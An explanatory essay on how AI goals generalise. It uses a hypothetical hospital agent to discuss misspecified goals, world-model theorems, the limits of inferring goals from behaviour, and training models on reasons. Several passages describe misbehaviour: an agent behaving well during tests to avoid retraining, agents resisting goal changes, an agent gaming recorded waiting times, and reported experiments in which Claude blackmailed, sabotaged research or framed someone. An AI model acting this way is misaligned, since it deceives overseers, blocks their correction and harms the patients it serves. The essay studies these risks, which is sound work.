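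Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted how training on one affected the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity in the models' internal activity when they applied the values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45 out of an achievable maximum of about 0.89. Model size made little difference to which values were similar internally. Under one training method, the patterns of similarity in the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo correlated at 0.92. The designers of the hospital agent therefore can't infer the side effects of training on "put patients' health first" from its wording, and a larger model might well have similar side effects.

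### A small error applied everywhere

Suppose the designers define health as survival and recovery, which covers most of what they care about but omits the comfort of dying patients, which currently gets 5% of the budget. An agent that mostly follows precedent would probably leave that money alone. An agent that maximises survival and recovery would move all of it to other care, because every euro moved raises survival or recovery a little. A more skilled agent would also find more ways to exploit the omission, for example in staffing and building plans.

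An agent with a compact goal also has a reason to protect it. The fourth agent might behave well during tests so that managers don't retrain it to care about health instead of the published score.

The third agent has the same kind of reason to resist changes to its goal, and its resistance would protect patients if managers mistakenly tried to make it care about the score. But managers who can't tell the two agents apart would want both to accept correction. So even an agent with a correct goal about health also needs to let people change that goal when they think it is wrong.

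Context-bound values might make an agent less likely to resist retraining, because a plan to avoid it needs support from whichever values are active when the agent makes the plan. But they don't rule out resistance, since the person in the shard theory example who turned down law school was also protecting their current values.

### Messy agents

In the online discussion of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Rohin Shah said it was plausible that ordinary training would produce agents with broad skills but no clear separation between a goal and the ability to pursue it. He compared them to people, who may plan to have a family and later decide to devote their lives to public service. No single objective would describe what such an agent pursues in unfamiliar situations.

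Shah said that these agents could be more dangerous than ones with an explicit goal, for example because they change their objectives. They could also be safer, such as if people can convince them to adopt goals similar to our own. The hospital's second agent might learn from a critical audit to value honest accounts, or to value passing audits.

Another participant asked how anyone could know that an agent as messy as a human was reliably following norms, since it might change its mind about those too. For example, a person who seldom thinks strategically can read something on the internet and decide to start. One proposal was to use interpretability and verification to force a clean separation, if this didn't make the agent much less efficient. Shah suspected the messy version would be more efficient, and he didn't know whether the separation would make agents safer.

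A more optimistic argument is that an agent's motives can be strange and still be good enough. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no person would make, yet they can be reliable enough to use. If current language models behave acceptably because of a mix of unfamiliar drives, a similar mix might work in stronger models. But stronger models will have more options and work in more unfamiliar situations, so the behaviour of current models is limited evidence of how stronger ones will behave.

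### Why facts correct beliefs but not values

Some alignment researchers argue that capable agents tend to correct their mistaken beliefs but not their mistaken values. Suppose the hospital agent has learned that flu admissions always peak in January. One year they peak in December, the wards overflow and the agent's plan fails. This failure is bad for almost any goal the agent might have, so it has a reason to find and fix the error.

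Suppose the agent has also learned to value short recorded waiting times instead of prompt treatment. A plan that leaves patients waiting in a corridor where nobody records them then succeeds by the agent's own standard. The agent may know that managers would object, but it has no reason to treat its preference as a mistake.

General skill improves the score on almost any task, so training can teach useful skills even when the designers have made mistakes. For example, a model can still learn to plan from a budget simulator with the wrong prices. But good values improve the score only where the feedback reflects them, and simplicity bias may not help if raters prefer agreeable reports to candid ones. Larger models and longer training should therefore improve skill more dependably than values.

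An important exception is an agent whose overriding goal is to do what the managers would want. It has a reason to treat their objections as evidence, so ignoring the patients in the corridor becomes a factual mistake about its task, which it can correct just as it can correct its belief about flu. This favours a compact goal, but only one that refers to what people want. Designers would have to instil that goal accurately enough for it to prevail over the agent's other motives.

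### A theorem about world models

The claim about beliefs has a mathematical counterpart. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, that the agent can observe it fully, and that every state is reachable from every other.

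The agent receives goals with up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. For each goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof obtains this estimate by offering the agent choices between two goals. As a simplified example, suppose a reminder letter brings a patient to an appointment 70% of the time. The agent can aim either for at most k successes from 100 letters or for more than k. A competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is small and switch to "at most k" when k reaches around 70, so the switching point gives an estimate of the probability. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the formula limits the error to about 0.105 for 51 steps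 and 0.033 for 501.

The theorem shows that the policy contains this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also applies only to goals with more than one step, since an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal without learning these probabilities. In a simulated environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

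*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. But an agent doesn't always have to learn everything. If all states look identical, the best policy may not depend on the probabilities.

Generality is a demanding condition. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if goals can be arbitrarily long, an imperfect agent of a common kind can't keep its failure rate below any fixed limit on all of them. The paper therefore certifies an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. The hospital agent might know exactly how staffing affects waiting times but have a poor model of rare diseases, because experience corrects its beliefs only where they affect its success.

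The theorem does not carry over directly to goals. It assumes that people give the agent its goals, and it shows what the agent must know to achieve them. An agent that wants healthy patients and one that wants a high score must both learn the same model of the hospital because it is useful to both, but neither needs the other's goal. Unless training includes cases that distinguish the two goals, no theorem about performance alone could show that an agent has the intended one.

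### What behaviour reveals about a goal

Competence doesn't guarantee that an agent has the right goal, and observers can't work out which goal it has from its behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour does not uniquely determine both what an agent wants and how it plans. If the hospital agent closes a clinic and patients get sicker, it may want to save money and plan well, or want healthy patients and plan badly. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem. Observers also need normative assumptions, such as what counts as a mistake, and they can't get these from observation alone.

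Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, set bad planning aside. They consider an AI that knows exactly what its decisions lead to in its training environment and chooses the best one according to its own world model. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that is also affected by blood pressure. The question is what it would choose for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. These are the shares of healthy patients under two causal models that fit the training data equally well:

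| Situation | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An observer who doesn't know which model the AI has learned can't predict its choice, although its goal is known.

An unknown goal makes prediction harder still. If the AI pursues a proxy for health and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the AI's behaviour in training doesn't rule out any decision elsewhere. Knowing something about the relationship helps. Suppose the proxy agrees with health for at least 90% of healthy patients. The AI's preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is then at least −0.64, compared with −0.4 if its goal is known and −1 if the relationship is unknown. Treatment 0 is ruled out only if this minimum is above zero, so it remains possible in all three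 cases.

Observing the AI in several environments can narrow the range, which is a reason to test the hospital agents on varied tasks. But these calculations assume that the agent has the same utility function throughout. If its values change with context, its past behaviour should usually be an even weaker guide.

### Judging is easier than acting

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that alignment should generalise further than capabilities. Human values are abundant in pretraining data, and it's easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about. Most people can tell that a hospital is failing if it turns away emergency patients to save money, but few could run one. A model might therefore learn to recognise good outcomes before it can cause very bad ones, and developers could use its judgement to guide its training.

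This is a good reply to the claim that human values are too complicated for a model to learn. It is a weaker reply to the argument about correction, because a model can know what people value and still pursue something else. Judging an outcome is also easier than judging a plan. A person who condemns a hospital for turning away patients might approve the budget that caused it, if the connection was hard to find among thousands of entries. A model acting as judge could make similar mistakes, and training against it would reward plans that exploit them.

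*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, an online review of the dispute, attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy and supervision AI systems will have. This seems right, because frequent supervision lets a good judge correct many errors before they matter, while an agent that works alone for months has to rely on the values it already has. The review is mostly pessimistic but suggests some approaches that might work.

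### Teaching reasons instead of narrow rules

Anthropic's 2026 constitution argues for teaching models the reasons for good behaviour over teaching them narrow rules. A rule such as "never cut a clinic's budget by more than 10%" is easy to check, but it doesn't help the hospital agent decide whether to close a ward or delay a new scanner. An agent that understands why the rule exists can apply that reason to both decisions. Narrow training can also change behaviour far outside its subject, so a model trained on a rule may learn more than its designers intended.

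Kutasov and colleagues tested part of this idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using scenarios that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of cases. They then trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant always resisted, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the training answers also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant made the right choice in both datasets, so the difference came from the rest of its answers.

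Training on less similar examples worked too. In another dataset, the user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. The model did as well with 3 million tokens (pieces of text) of this data as with about 85 million tokens of the tempting scenarios, and it behaved better in a broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered. The rate of misbehaviour was 19 times higher without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to match the constitution.

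In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. This is some evidence that training can instil values that carry over to new contexts. However, the evidence comes from the company that makes the models, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they lack systematic evidence about how the methods scale.

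The experiment compared reasons with bare demonstrations, so it doesn't show that reasons work better than explicit rules. It also mixed reasons with rules. To produce the best set of answers to the tempting scenarios, the researchers instructed the model to think carefully about its role, but also to oppose "deviating from established guidelines and regulations" and to leave final decisions to humans. Some of the reasons the model learned were therefore reasons to follow rules.

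A model can also state good reasons without acting on them. *Self-CTRL* (2026) reports that language models often break their own stated principles. It uses reinforcement learning to make a model either describe its behaviour more accurately or behave more like its description. The second method brought answers to safety-related requests closer to the model's stated rules without increasing unnecessary refusals. However, a model can be consistent and still follow the wrong rules. The hospital's fourth agent would be consistent if it announced that it was maximising the published score and then did so, though the managers would then know what to correct.
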